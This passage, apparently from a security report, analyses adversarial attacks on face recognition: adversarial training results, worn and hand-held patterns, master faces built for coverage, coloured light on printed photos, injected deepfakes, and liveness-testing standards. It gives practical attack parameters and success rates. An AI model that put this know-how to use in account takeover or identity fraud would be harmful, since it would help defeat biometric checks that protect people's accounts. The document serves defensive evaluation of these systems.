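The obvious remedy is to include adversarial examples in the training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average cost *J*(θ, *x*, *y*) over the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst cost that an attacker could cause at each example:

minimise over θ the average of max *J*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*), with no entry of δ larger than ε

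The inner maximisation finds the most damaging change allowed, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to withstand it. Nobody can find that change exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it with a gradient attack, which they have to repeat as the weights change. If the attack takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on ordinary digits and digits altered by their one-step attack, giving both equal weight. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, as expected from the arithmetic with 10,000 pixels.

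In their results, digits altered to fool the old network caused a 19.6% error rate in the new one, slightly more than the 17.9% from digits altered to fool the new network itself. Attacks designed for the new network should have fooled it more often. The new network may have still had weak points, but its gradient had become a poor guide to them. *Hardening Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Cascades* (2018) reports that attackers easily got past many early forms of adversarial training. The paper mentions a related explanation, that the loss changes very sharply close to the training examples, so the gradient at an example gives little information about the loss a short distance away. It also cites a 2017 digit classifier, trained on worst-case examples, that kept an accuracy of at least 81% against attackers who knew all its weights.

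Other types of defence have a poor record too. Some use a second classifier to detect and reject altered inputs, and others try to clean the input before the network sees it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis found ineffective. Breaking a single defence no longer counts as a research contribution, so papers break eight, ten or thirteen at a time. Carlini and colleagues add that attackers can often break a defence without using gradients, and hiding the gradient doesn't protect against such attacks.

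Defences are hard to test because they can be judged only against the attacks that somebody has tried. If those attacks were not designed with the defence in mind, a good result may mean only that they missed the changes that would have fooled the network. Every figure for accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit for the chosen ε, and a better attack can lower it.

It is less clear how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered input. Marchiori and colleagues note that it can cause significant losses, and *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) proposes giving the network an extra "dummy" class to ease the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Yet in several experiments accuracy hardly fell. Goodfellow and colleagues even saw the error rate on unaltered digits drop from 0.94% to 0.84%. In Marchiori and colleagues' tests, only one of nine training methods noticeably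 reduced accuracy, by about 4%.

The likely reason is that the last of these experiments used a mild form of the treatment. The researchers altered only 20% of the training pictures, and for most of the methods they prepared these in advance instead of recomputing the most damaging alterations as the network changed. The full version trains a network not to rely on any feature that a small change can overturn. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that such features are useful, accuracy must fall. A face login would then reject more customers at the same false match rate.

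A mild treatment can also make a network easier to fool. In 20.53% of the comparisons by Marchiori and colleagues, the trained network was fooled more easily than an untrained one. These failures are less alarming because nearly three-quarters of them involved attacks that had fooled the untrained network less than 20% of the time. Pairs in which the attacker's network differed from the defender's in both architecture and class balance made up half of all pairs tested and produced 61% of the failures, a modest concentration, though Marchiori and colleagues stress it.

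Serrano and colleagues trained their deepfake detectors the same way, again with 20% altered pictures. The table gives the average success rate of three attacks, including the gradient-sign attack and PGD, before and after several kinds of training.

| Training | Same architecture | Different architecture | Same architecture, second dataset | Different architecture, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
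| Ordinary | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| With gradient-sign examples | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| With PGD examples | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| With examples from all three attacks | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| With all three attacks and all five architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

On the first dataset the improvement was large, and the detectors stayed about as accurate on unaltered pictures. On the second, every kind of training in the table made the detectors slightly worse. The protection was also partly specific to the attacks used in training. When Serrano and colleagues left one attack out of the training and then tested with it, it succeeded between 29.7% and 35.7% of the time against detectors of the same architecture.

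Even the 1.1% makes the defence look stronger than it would be against a determined attacker. Serrano and colleagues computed all the altered pictures using the original detectors, before adversarial training, and then tested the retrained ones on them. Marchiori and colleagues did the same. Neither study tested an attacker who had a copy of the retrained network and computed new changes against it, which is how researchers broke many of the earlier defences.

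## Adversarial patterns and master faces against face recognition

The calculated changes described so far require control over every pixel, which an attacker standing in front of a camera doesn't have. To get around this, researchers have tried calculating either a pattern for a small object that the attacker wears or holds, or a master face, which is a whole face designed to match as many enrolled people as possible.

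### What happens to a pattern between the computer and the camera

The best-known early pattern is on the printed eyeglass frames that Mahmood Sharif and three colleagues presented in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). The survey of 40 papers on such physical attacks by Wang and colleagues begins with that year. Paik and colleagues say the frames attack needs the system's similarity scores for the enrolled person, which an ordinary login doesn't reveal.

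Glasses cover little of the face, but the attacker can make them any colour, so each affected pixel can change a lot. In a linear score with equal-sized weights, the effect is proportional to the sum of the changes. Changing all 37,632 numbers in a cropped face by 0.01 gives a sum of about 376. Changing a tenth of them by 0.5 gives about 1,880, five times as much. Real networks are less linear over such large changes, so this is only a rough guide, but it explains why researchers who moved from altering image files to fooling cameras stopped trying to make their patterns invisible.

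Printing degrades the pattern first. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Pixels to Reality* that printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show, so printed patterns need careful colour calibration. If the cropped face is 17 centimetres wide and the network receives 112 pixels across, each pixel averages about 1.5 millimetres of the scene, so finer detail is also lost. Researchers therefore often add a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, which produces smoother patterns.

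Lighting changes the colours again. A warm lamp weakens the blues, and strong sunlight can turn the lighter parts of the pattern pure white, which erases the differences between them.

Turning the head to the side changes the pattern's shape in the camera image. Login software can straighten a tilted head, but simple rotation and scaling cannot undo a sideways turn. When the head turns by an angle θ, a flat pattern facing forward appears to shrink to cos θ of its width, which is 97% at 15 degrees, 87% at 30 and 50% at 60.

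The usual remedy is to calculate the pattern for many conditions at once:

maximise over *p* the average of *S*(*t*(*x*, *p*)) over random conditions *t*

Here *x* is the attacker's picture, *p* is the pattern, *t* randomly changes the brightness, angle and blur, and *S* measures how well the attack works on the result. A pattern that scores well on average should also work under conditions that nobody simulated exactly.

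*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested four general-purpose black-box methods for altering pictures of fake faces so that a liveness network would accept them. After random changes in light, angle and sharpness, the altered pictures fooled the network only 2% to 47% of the time, depending on the method. When the search itself included these random changes, all four methods failed completely. The paper's own method, which changes only the overall colour of the picture, still worked, but it needed an average of 24,315 queries instead of 76.

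### Recent tests of worn and hand-held patterns

Evasion is easier than impersonation because the template can move away in any direction, rather than towards one chosen point. Two recent tests with real cameras tried only evasion.

In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) calculated a grey patch to wear on the forehead. They used only the similarity scores from a copy of ArcFace, an open face-recognition model, and needed about 10,000 queries. Under the limits they list for Microsoft's cloud face service, that many queries would take about eight hours at the free rate of 20 a minute, or 17 minutes at the standard paid rate of 10 a second. These limits slow the search for a pattern but don't prevent it, while a login that locks after a few failures makes the search much harder.

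The researchers first pasted the patch onto photographs digitally. On one standard set of photographs, ArcFace then failed to match 80.7% of the pairs, each of which showed the same person with and without the patch. FaceNet, an older model not used to calculate the patch, failed on 86.4%. For comparison, the researchers pasted a piece of a stranger's forehead in the same place instead of the calculated pattern. FaceNet still failed on 68.2% of the pairs, but ArcFace failed on only 5.7%. FaceNet evidently copes badly with anything unusual on the forehead, so its 86.4% is weak evidence that the calculated pattern transfers between models. The ArcFace result is much better evidence that the calculation itself mattered.

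Ten people then wore printed patches and walked towards a camera for a minute at a time, turning their heads by up to 15 degrees. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of the video frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. Kaznacheev and colleagues describe no liveness check and give no video results for people wearing a plain patch. They list results for both indoor light and outdoor daylight, but they describe the tests as indoor in their discussion of limitations.

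The share of frames in which recognition fails also differs from the share of people who go unrecognized. If recognition fails in 65% of frames, the person is still correctly matched in the other 35%, and a surveillance system that combines evidence from the whole video would probably identify them. Someone trying to stay hidden needs recognition to fail in nearly every frame, while an impersonator may need only one false match, so a low success rate per frame can be enough for impersonation.

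Leonenkova and colleagues showed the pattern on a phone held near the attacker's mouth instead of printing it. They calculated patterns on three open models and tested them on a commercial face-recognition camera whose internals they did not know. Five volunteers each tried five patterns five times, for 125 trials per method. The camera failed to name the right person in 56% of trials with a smoothed version of the pattern and 48% with an unsmoothed one. With three older methods, it failed in 24% to 28% of trials.

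These numbers support premise 2 for evasion, since the patterns worked on a product that the researchers could not inspect. They also support part of premise 3, because a real camera captured the patterns. How far the results apply to other products is unclear, because the researchers tested one camera and do not say whether it checked for liveness. They report that a blank screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition, but do not say how many trials they ran. They expected smoothing to matter less on a screen than on paper. The smoothed pattern did better, but a difference of ten trials among five people could easily be chance.

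Their test on Face++, a commercial online face-matching service, is harder to interpret because they report only how similar the service found pictures with and without a pattern, not its threshold for a match. The new patterns lowered the similarity to 0.755 and 0.777, compared with 0.784 to 0.804 for the older ones, but these figures alone do not show whether the service would have rejected anyone.

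Evasion is also of little use for taking over an account, because the system denies access to anyone it fails to recognise. It might benefit people on a watchlist, or banned customers who want to open a second account with a firm that searches for duplicates. A guard or clerk would notice a phone held against the mouth, so the attack suits unattended cameras.

The *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) was a contest that covered both evasion and impersonation. In one track, teams had to detect altered pictures, and in the other they had to build face-recognition models that still worked on such pictures. The organisers calculated the attacks on an ArcFace model that was not in the contest, so the attacks succeeded only if they also worked on models they had not been designed for. The final test included 220,000 impersonation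 attempts made by two methods and 44,000 evasion attempts made by four. Two of the evasion methods, a grid of black lines and a crude corruption of pixel values, used no model.

The final test used good-quality photographs like those in visa applications, and all the contest's attacks were digital files. The results therefore show how defences compare against injected or uploaded pictures, but not how printing, light and pose affect a pattern. The contest also left out liveness detection, which an impersonator would have to pass at a real login.

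### Coloured light on a printed photograph

Cao and colleagues took a different approach to impersonation, in which the attacker shines coloured light on a printed photograph of the account holder. The photograph makes the face match easy, and the light is meant to get it past the liveness check. This is a presentation attack because a real camera photographs a paper face. It is also close to an adversarial example, since a program searches for colours that make the liveness network err. To a person, the result still looks like a photograph under a coloured lamp.

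The researchers built a pipeline from a liveness network, a picture-quality check and a face matcher. They trained the liveness network on part of a public collection of 1,300 videos of 50 people. The network accepted 7% of the printed photographs without coloured light and 96% with the most effective arrangement of light and camera. The reported success rate against the whole pipeline was 88%. The lamp and tripod cost less than $38.

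Read literally, the definition of success makes the 88% the share of correct matches among photographs that had already passed the liveness and quality checks. If the researchers counted it that way, correct matches would make up at most 0.96 × 0.88, or about 84%, of all photographs. Either way, this pipeline was clearly easy to fool in good conditions.

The attack succeeded much less often when the camera was at an angle. The researchers chose three colours that had worked on many pictures and took 100 photographs with each colour at each of two camera angles. With the camera facing the print, 87%, 64% and 52% of the attempts got through the pipeline. With the camera 30 degrees to one side, 42%, 35% and 24% did. Two of these colours also fooled a second liveness network, which had a much larger training set, in 31.6% and 10.5% of attempts with simulated pictures.

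Commercial products did much better. Cao and colleagues took 500 photographs with random colours, angles and distances and submitted them to the liveness models of two companies, which accepted 10.6% and 3.2%. The rates were low partly because the companies required some of the area around the face to be visible, which exposed the edges of the paper. One company's system was also sensitive to lighting and often rejected coloured scenes before they reached the liveness model.

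The comparison with the 88% is slightly unfair to the attack, because the researchers could not query the commercial models often enough to tune the colours to them. But they give no acceptance rate for plain prints on these models, so the coloured light may have raised the rate little or not at all.

Even a 3.2% chance of passing the liveness check matters if the attacker can try repeatedly. Over ten independent tries, the chance of passing at least once would be 1 − 0.968¹⁰, or about 28%. At 10.6% per try, it would be about 67%. Real tries with the same print are unlikely to be independent, since whatever reveals the paper once will often reveal it again.

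Cao and colleagues also tried adversarial training with coloured pictures, then let the attacker search again on the retrained network. The attack's success rate against the pipeline in simulation fell from 94% to 77%, and the average search grew from 24,315 to more than 33,000 queries. This is a stricter test than the one Serrano and colleagues ran on deepfake detectors, which reused old attack pictures, and the improvement was correspondingly modest.

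The second half of the study is a survey on which attacks matter most. The researchers recruited 40 anonymous people, whom they describe as working in the industry, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants saw examples of several kinds of attack with their reported performance. Of the participants, 78% thought visible attacks, such as patches and coloured light, were more harmful in practice than imperceptible ones, and 98% thought them easier to carry out. Half said customers had already reported problems with visible attacks. The researchers conclude that visible but easy attacks threaten commercial systems more than imperceptible ones.

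The survey is weak evidence about how often such attacks happen, because it had few participants, measured opinions, and included the researchers' own attack among those being rated. Their general point is still reasonable. Nobody at an unattended door would notice a purple face, so an attacker gains nothing by making the change invisible. Cost and reliability matter more, and on both, a calculated pattern should be compared with a better fake of the account holder's face, which needs no access to the network.

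### Master faces and the coverage idea

A master face is useful to an attacker who has no picture of the account holder. It works because networks spread people's templates unevenly. In four open models that Paik and colleagues examined, similarity thresholds between 0.29 and 0.34 gave a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. If templates of 512 numbers were equally likely to point in any direction, two strangers would exceed a similarity of 0.3 in fewer than one in a hundred billion comparisons. Real templates therefore crowd into a small part of the available space. If some spots within it are more crowded than others, a face whose template lies in one of them will match more people than an average face does.

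If a service has 100,000 customers and an FMR of 1 in 10,000, an average stranger's face would match about ten of them, while a face in a dense spot might match fifty. The best face for a second try is the one that matches the most customers the first one missed. Another face from the same spot would add few, because it would match mostly the same fifty.

For *Q* tries, the attacker wants *Q* templates *z*₁ to *z*_Q that maximise coverage:

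coverage = the share of customers' templates *t* for which cos(*z*ᵢ, *t*) exceeds the threshold for at least one *i*

This is a maximum coverage problem. The coverage equals the attacker's chance of entering a randomly picked account, provided the attacker can make pictures with exactly those templates and the service allows *Q* tries.

Huy Nguyen and colleagues in 2020 and Ron Shmelkin and colleagues in 2021 claimed that a few synthetic faces could match many people. Both groups used a program that generates realistic faces and searched its outputs for those that matched the most identities. Their work attracted a lot of attention because it seemed to show that an attacker who knew nothing about the victim could succeed much more often than the false match rate (FMR).

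Paik and colleagues describe later studies that found serious limits to master faces. The faces rarely worked on a network other than the one the attacker had computed them for. In 2022, Philipp Terhörst and colleagues pointed out that several of the successes involved networks that were already outdated. Members of both original groups also published work that year showing that the attack depended heavily on the choice of network. Against an unknown modern system, it seemed no better than trying random faces.

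Paik and colleagues reopened the question in 2026 with two changes. They first worked out which templates would give the best coverage and then made faces to fit them, instead of searching among generated faces. They also gave the attacker access to the same commercial face-matching service that the target uses. Companies often disclose their supplier, and anyone can pay to compare their own pictures on the service. The attacker can learn from the scores how the service arranges templates, without ever receiving a customer's picture or score.

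The tests covered Amazon's face-comparison service and three recent open models, with two sets of photographs standing in for enrolled customers. An attack on a customer counted as successful if at least one submitted face matched. Learning the arrangement of templates in Amazon's service cost about $100, a one-time expense for an attacker.

### How large the gains are

The paper's headline result is a gain of 1.75 to 9.5 times over random faces, at an FMR of 1 in 100,000 and with 5 to 30 tries. The 9.5 came from one of the open models with five tries, where the success rate rose from 0.008% to 0.076%. On Amazon's service, to which the $100 applies, the gains were 1.75 to 6.57 times. The appendix includes a slightly lower gain of 1.63 times for another open model.

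The extreme values are based on very few matches. The photographs behind the 9.5 came from a collection of 13,233, so 0.076% is at most ten matches. The 1.75 on Amazon's service comes from a success rate of 0.014% among 10,572 photographs, or one or two matches. Results with thirty tries and looser thresholds are more reliable because they involve many more matches. In the table, each range shows the results for the two sets of photographs, and the last column shows the highest result for any of the open models.

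| FMR | Thirty random faces, Amazon | Thirty master faces, Amazon | Thirty master faces, best open-model result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.9–3.3% | 5.2–7.4% | 12.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.29–0.33% | 0.82–1.04% | 2.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.041–0.045% | 0.11–0.15% | 0.31% |

At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one of thirty independent random tries succeeds should be about 3 in 10,000. A gain of 9.5 on every try would raise that to 28.5 in 10,000. Paik and colleagues measured a rate as high as 31 in 10,000 with thirty tries, which is above that figure because random faces also did slightly better in the tests than the simple estimate predicts.

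Buying access to the service does not explain all of the improvement. Paik and colleagues also computed master faces on a model of their own and submitted them to the other systems without learning anything about those systems. With thirty tries and an FMR of 1 in 10,000, these faces matched 0.47% to 0.57% of people on Amazon's service, fewer than the tailored faces did but more than random ones. On one open model they did at least as well as the tailored faces, with rates of 1.08% and 1.66% against 0.90% and 1.62%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the better method of choosing faces, which counts against the earlier conclusion that master faces cannot beat the FMR on modern systems. With only five tries, however, the untailored faces often did no better than random faces on Amazon's service.

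### One account, a million accounts and the liveness check

Master faces add little, in absolute terms, to an attacker's chance of entering one particular account. On Amazon's service at an FMR of 1 in 100,000, thirty master faces would succeed on about one in 650 to 880 accounts. At 1 in 10,000, the least strict rate that NIST allows for logins, the chance is about 1%. An attacker who has chosen a victim can often find a photograph of that person online, which will usually match far more reliably than any master face. Both must still pass the liveness check, where a master face has no advantage.

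The calculation is different for an attacker who doesn't care which account opens. If the attacker submits the same thirty faces to a million accounts at an FMR of 1 in 100,000, the results for Amazon's service imply about 1,140 to 1,530 matches, compared with 410 to 450 for random faces. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, there would be about 8,200 to 10,400 matches. The attacker needs no photographs of the victims, but the service must allow thirty tries at each account from equipment the attacker controls, and its staff must fail to notice the same faces being submitted to a million accounts.

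If a door's face recognition system compares each visitor with a list of employees, an attacker needs to match only one of them. If *ρ* is the success rate against one person, the chance of matching at least one of *N* independent people is 1 − (1 − *ρ*)ᴺ. For 1,000 employees and *ρ* = 0.153%, the higher Amazon result at an FMR of 1 in 100,000, that chance is 78%. Thirty random faces would have about a 36% chance, so a door with this threshold would be insecure even without this attack.

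Premise 1 clearly holds for these faces. Those computed for Amazon's service look like white men to a person, but they also matched women and people of other ethnic groups. Paik and colleagues attribute this appearance to the photographs they used to reconstruct the faces. Those photographs came from a collection that probably contains many white men.

Premise 3 is untested. The researchers submitted all the master faces as files, with no camera or liveness detection, and did not attack any real login. They left presenting the faces to a sensor for later work.

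The commercial results for coloured light allow a rough estimate of how much liveness detection might reduce the gain. Suppose a printed master face passes liveness as often as those prints did, 10.6% or 3.2% of the time, and that passing is independent of matching. The 1,140 to 1,530 matches in a million accounts would then fall to roughly 40 to 160. Thirty live strangers with unaltered faces would still get 410 to 450 matches, since a liveness check is supposed to accept them. A printed master face does better than a live stranger only if its gain exceeds 1 divided by its chance of passing liveness, or about 9.4 at a 10.6% pass rate and 31 at 3.2%. With thirty tries, the gain on Amazon's service was at most 3.4.

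## Fake faces shown to the camera or fed into the video stream

If an attacker has a good photograph of the account holder, or a deepfake made from one, success depends on whether the system detects that the account holder isn't physically present.

### Why a better face matcher doesn't help

Developers train a face matcher to accept any picture of the right person, despite differences in age, pose, lighting and camera. A photo that a customer posted online differs from her enrolled picture in just those ways. In the three-number example, her own face scored 0.96. If a print of her photo also scores 0.96, no threshold can accept her face and reject the print.

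A deepfake is a less exact copy, but it can still match well. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tests two face-swap programs, one of which takes the victim's identity from a face-recognition template. Its output should therefore score well with any matcher that works similarly. *Face Deepfakes* (2025), a review article, evaluates how well leading generators fool advanced face-recognition models. It notes that deepfakes have difficulty fooling physical checks, such as those at borders, but that there is evidence they can fool online ones. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) state that a biometric comparison "does not prevent these attacks".

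The system therefore needs evidence that a living person was in front of the camera and that the picture really came from that camera.

### What liveness checks look for

Passive liveness detection examines a picture or video without asking the user to do anything. Paper has a texture and visible edges, a screen may show glare or a faint pattern from its pixels, and a mask reflects light differently from skin. Video can also reveal slight changes in skin colour with each heartbeat. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, recommends checking for this signal because synthetic faces often lack it. Some phones have extra hardware, such as a distance sensor, that can expose a flat print.

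Active liveness detection asks the user to do something, such as turn their head or read out a phrase. Some systems flash colours from the phone's screen in random order and check that the face reflects them. A photograph can't respond, and an old recording is unlikely to show the right response to a random request.

Injection removes some of these cues. The table compares a printed photo with two kinds of injected video. One is a live face swap, in which software replaces the attacker's face with the victim's in each frame as the attacker moves.

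| Cue | Printed photo shown to the camera | Injected recording of the victim | Injected live face swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper texture or edges | Often visible | Absent | Absent |
| Depth reading | Flat | Missing, unless the attacker forges it | Missing, unless the attacker forges it |
| Response to a random prompt | None | Wrong or none | Correct, because the attacker performs it |
| Traces of synthesis | None | None | Possible |
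| Signs of a false camera | None | Possible | Possible |

Passing a request to move is weak evidence against a live face swap, because when the attacker turns their head, the victim's face turns in the video. Firc and colleagues cite earlier studies that demonstrated this weakness in commercial liveness services and in the ready-made software that developers build into phone apps. A request can still help if it calls for something that is difficult for the face-swap program to render, such as a sharp turn or a hand in front of the face. The passive check may then find flaws that were absent while the attacker sat still.

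Injection attack detection looks for signs that the picture didn't come from a real camera. It may check for a virtual camera, a program that supplies video as if it were a physical camera, or for software that imitates a phone. These checks are difficult on equipment the attacker owns. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) note in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* that a virtual camera on a personal device is not easy to distinguish from the physical one.

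### Measuring both kinds of error

Testers measure liveness detection with two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system classifies as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it classifies as attacks. As with false matches and false non-matches, moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other.

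Suppose a bank receives 100,000 remote applications, of which 500 are attacks, and its liveness check accepts 2% of attacks (its APCER) and rejects 5% of genuine applicants (its BPCER). The check stops 490 attacks and lets ten through. It also rejects 4,975 of the 99,500 genuine applicants, so only about 9% of the people it rejects are attackers. A stricter threshold with an APCER of 0.4% and a BPCER of 15% would stop eight more attacks but reject 9,950 more genuine applicants.

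An impostor must pass the liveness check and also match the target's face. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of attacks that get through the whole system. In this example, 2% of the fakes pass the liveness check. If the matcher accepts 90% of those, the IAPAR is 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8%, and nine of the 500 attackers succeed.

An average can also hide a serious weakness. The 500 fakes in the example could be 450 printed photos, none of which pass, and 50 masks, ten of which pass. The average APCER is still 2%, but an attacker who uses a mask has a one in five chance of passing. Testers therefore calculate the rate separately for each type of fake.

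### NIST's test of passive software

Ngan and colleagues tested 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 pictures and videos of attacks and 21,000 of genuine faces. The nine types of attack were all publicly documented, so developers could have prepared for them. NIST kept the test images private and afterwards named only the attack types that algorithms from several developers detected well.

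The table shows the results for impersonation from still pictures. Each percentage comes from whichever algorithm did best on that measure, so no single product achieved all of them.

| Type of fake | Attack pictures | Attacks missed when 1% of genuine pictures are rejected | Genuine pictures rejected when 1% of attacks are missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0.03% |
| Printed photo or screen | 1,417 | 0% | 0.01% |
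| Printed photo or screen, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 20% |

The best algorithms stopped almost all of the familiar fakes, but not every known type. To miss only 1% of type 4 attacks, an operator would have to reject a fifth of genuine users, even with the algorithm that did best on this measure. Most of the 82 algorithms did much worse, and only a small percentage showed notable ability to detect attacks.

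The zoomed pictures left out the edges of the paper or screen and the hands holding it. Every algorithm made more errors on these pictures, and some made far more. The algorithms had evidently relied on the surroundings as well as the face. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that a commercial service did better when it required the area around the face to be visible.

A measured rate of 0% is also uncertain. If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level. For the 207 pictures of silicone masks, that is about 1.4%. Pictures of the same mask or wearer are not fully independent, so the uncertainty is larger.

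Results also depended on what the developer had built the algorithm to find. On type 4 attacks, the best algorithm for detecting impersonation missed 13%, while the best for detecting people who hide their identity missed 62%. Both rejected 1% of genuine pictures. Combining the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms worked better than the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack. This suggests the algorithms made different mistakes, so several together may catch a fake that fools one.

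The test covered only software that analyzes existing pictures or videos. It left out depth sensors and prompts to the user, either of which might have caught more of the fakes. It also left out injection attacks, which might have got past the software more easily. The results are from 2023, and both the fakes and the detectors have changed since then.

### More recent tests of commercial products

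The US Department of Homeland Security tested 18 commercial liveness systems in its Remote Identity Validation Rally, with results published in March 2026. Six were active systems tested with real users, and twelve were passive systems tested on samples collected earlier. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the passive systems met the minimum standard for accepting genuine users, but only one met the minimum for stopping attacks. That system wrongly accepted 1.7% of attacks (APCER) and wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of genuine attempts (BPCER).

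Three of the six active systems met the minimum standard for stopping attacks. One of them let no attacks through but rejected about 6% of genuine users, slightly above the 5% limit. Another let through 3.3% of attacks (its APCER) and rejected 4.8% of genuine users (its BPCER), and its transactions took 23 seconds on average. Premise 5 holds for most of the passive products by the organisers' standard, though a few products came close to stopping every fake.

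A system that stopped one class of fake did not always stop the others. The firm Aware said that its passive system blocked every class C attack in the rally, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*. But only one passive system met the minimum for stopping attacks, and it was not Aware's, so Aware's must have let through attacks from other classes. Laboratories usually use A, B and C for fakes that take increasing time, skill and equipment to make. If the rally did the same, Aware's system stopped elaborate fakes but missed some simpler ones.

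Results can also depend on the phone. In an earlier test by the same department, one passive system stopped every attack and kept its BPCER within the 3% limit on two Android phones but not on an iPhone 14 (Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*).

### A test with live face swaps

Firc and colleagues tested injected face swaps. Six volunteers each recorded six genuine sessions and twelve attack sessions, in which a face-swap program replaced their face with someone else's and a virtual camera fed the result into the system. The attacks used 24 identities, matched to the volunteers by sex and ethnic group to make the swaps more convincing. Each session began with two seconds of sitting still, followed by five to nine random actions, such as turning the head, smiling or covering an eye.

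The system, which the researchers built from open components, accepted two of 72 attacks (an APCER of 2.8%) and rejected four of 36 genuine sessions (a BPCER of 11.1%). With so few sessions, the true APCER could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 10%, and the true BPCER from about 3% to 26%, even if every session were independent. The system judged only the video and the user's responses and did not check for a virtual camera. A commercial product that did might stop more attacks, at least until the attacker found a way to hide the camera.

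The researchers tested whether the actions helped by using the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that the detector gives a random attack a higher "fake" score than a random genuine session. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.878 for the two seconds of sitting still and 0.988 for the average over the actions. The detector had not trained on either face-swap program, so a liveness check can sometimes catch unfamiliar kinds of fakes.

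Some of that improvement may have come from using more video rather than from the actions. An average over at least five clips is less noisy than a single clip's score, and the researchers did not compare the actions with sitting still for the same length of time. Single actions gave much smaller gains (see the table of AUC values).

| What the user does | First face-swap program | Second face-swap program |
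|---|---|---|
| Sits still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changes expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turns or leans the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covers part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combines two actions | 0.932 | 0.867 |

The second program was harder to detect when the person covered part of their face than when they sat still. This was the only difference in the table clearly larger than chance, but it is tentative because the researchers made eight comparisons without correcting for the number. They ran the program with a feature that keeps objects such as hands visible in front of the swapped face. This feature probably explains the result, but they did not repeat the test with it switched off. If the explanation is right, a prompt that exposed older face swaps can stop helping, or even make detection slightly harder, once developers improve the software.

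Attack sessions were also slower, because generating and transmitting the fake video takes time. The median time to complete an action was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions and 4.0 and 3.6 seconds with the two programs, so *When AI Meets Wall Street* recommends strict time limits. But separating attacks from genuine sessions by average response time gave an AUC of only 0.732, so a limit short enough to stop most attacks would also reject many genuine users. Faster computers will probably shorten the delay, while elderly or disabled customers will still need the extra time.

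### What the standards require

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection, defines the error rates and how laboratories should report them. It sets no pass mark, so a claim that a product conforms to it is of little use without the test results and conditions. For example, a test described in a letter from the American laboratory iBeta (2025) covered version 1.0 of one company's product in a browser on a single model of iPhone, and took about a week.

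The FIDO Alliance sets a pass mark for products that compare a selfie with an identity document. Under its January 2025 requirements, a laboratory tests the product with 15 subjects and 14 types of fake, including deepfake videos shown to the camera. The product must accept no more than 7% of attacks of any one type and fewer than 4% overall. These limits apply to the whole system, so an attack does not count as a success if the fake passes the liveness check but fails to match the document, or if it never produces a usable picture.

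FIDO also limits users to five transactions. If a fake succeeded exactly 7% of the time and the tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. A certified product may do much better than the 7% limit, since FIDO expects vendors to aim lower to be sure of passing, and repeated tries with the same fake are unlikely to be independent. Still, certification alone does not rule out a substantial success rate for a persistent attacker.

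FIDO requires vendors to document their protections against injection attacks and the laboratory to check the documents. The laboratory does not have to try an injection, though FIDO says future versions may include such tests. A buyer who sees a certificate with measured results for presentation attacks could therefore wrongly take it as proof of equal protection against injected deepfakes.

NIST's July 2025 guidelines require remote identity checks to keep the share of impostor presentation attacks accepted (IAPAR) below 7% in tests that follow ISO/IEC 30107-3. To counter injection and forged media, providers must use technical controls that increase confidence in the camera, such as virtual camera detection, and must analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery. They must also test their automated forgery detectors on available fakes, record the share missed, and report it on request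 to the organisations that rely on their checks. NIST recommends that providers authenticate the camera itself, but does not require it.

NIST's guidelines set no maximum for the share of injected or forged media that may get through. A provider whose forgery detector misses 30% of fakes could apparently meet the testing rule by documenting that figure. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against the guidelines, has added criteria for the injection rules, so independent assessors now check compliance with them (Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*).

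The European specification CEN/TS 18099 covers injection attacks. iProov (2025), which sells face checks, calls it the only testing standard designed specifically for these attacks and says an independent laboratory has certified iProov's product at the "High" level. Such a certificate is better evidence than a vendor's documents because the laboratory has to test the product.

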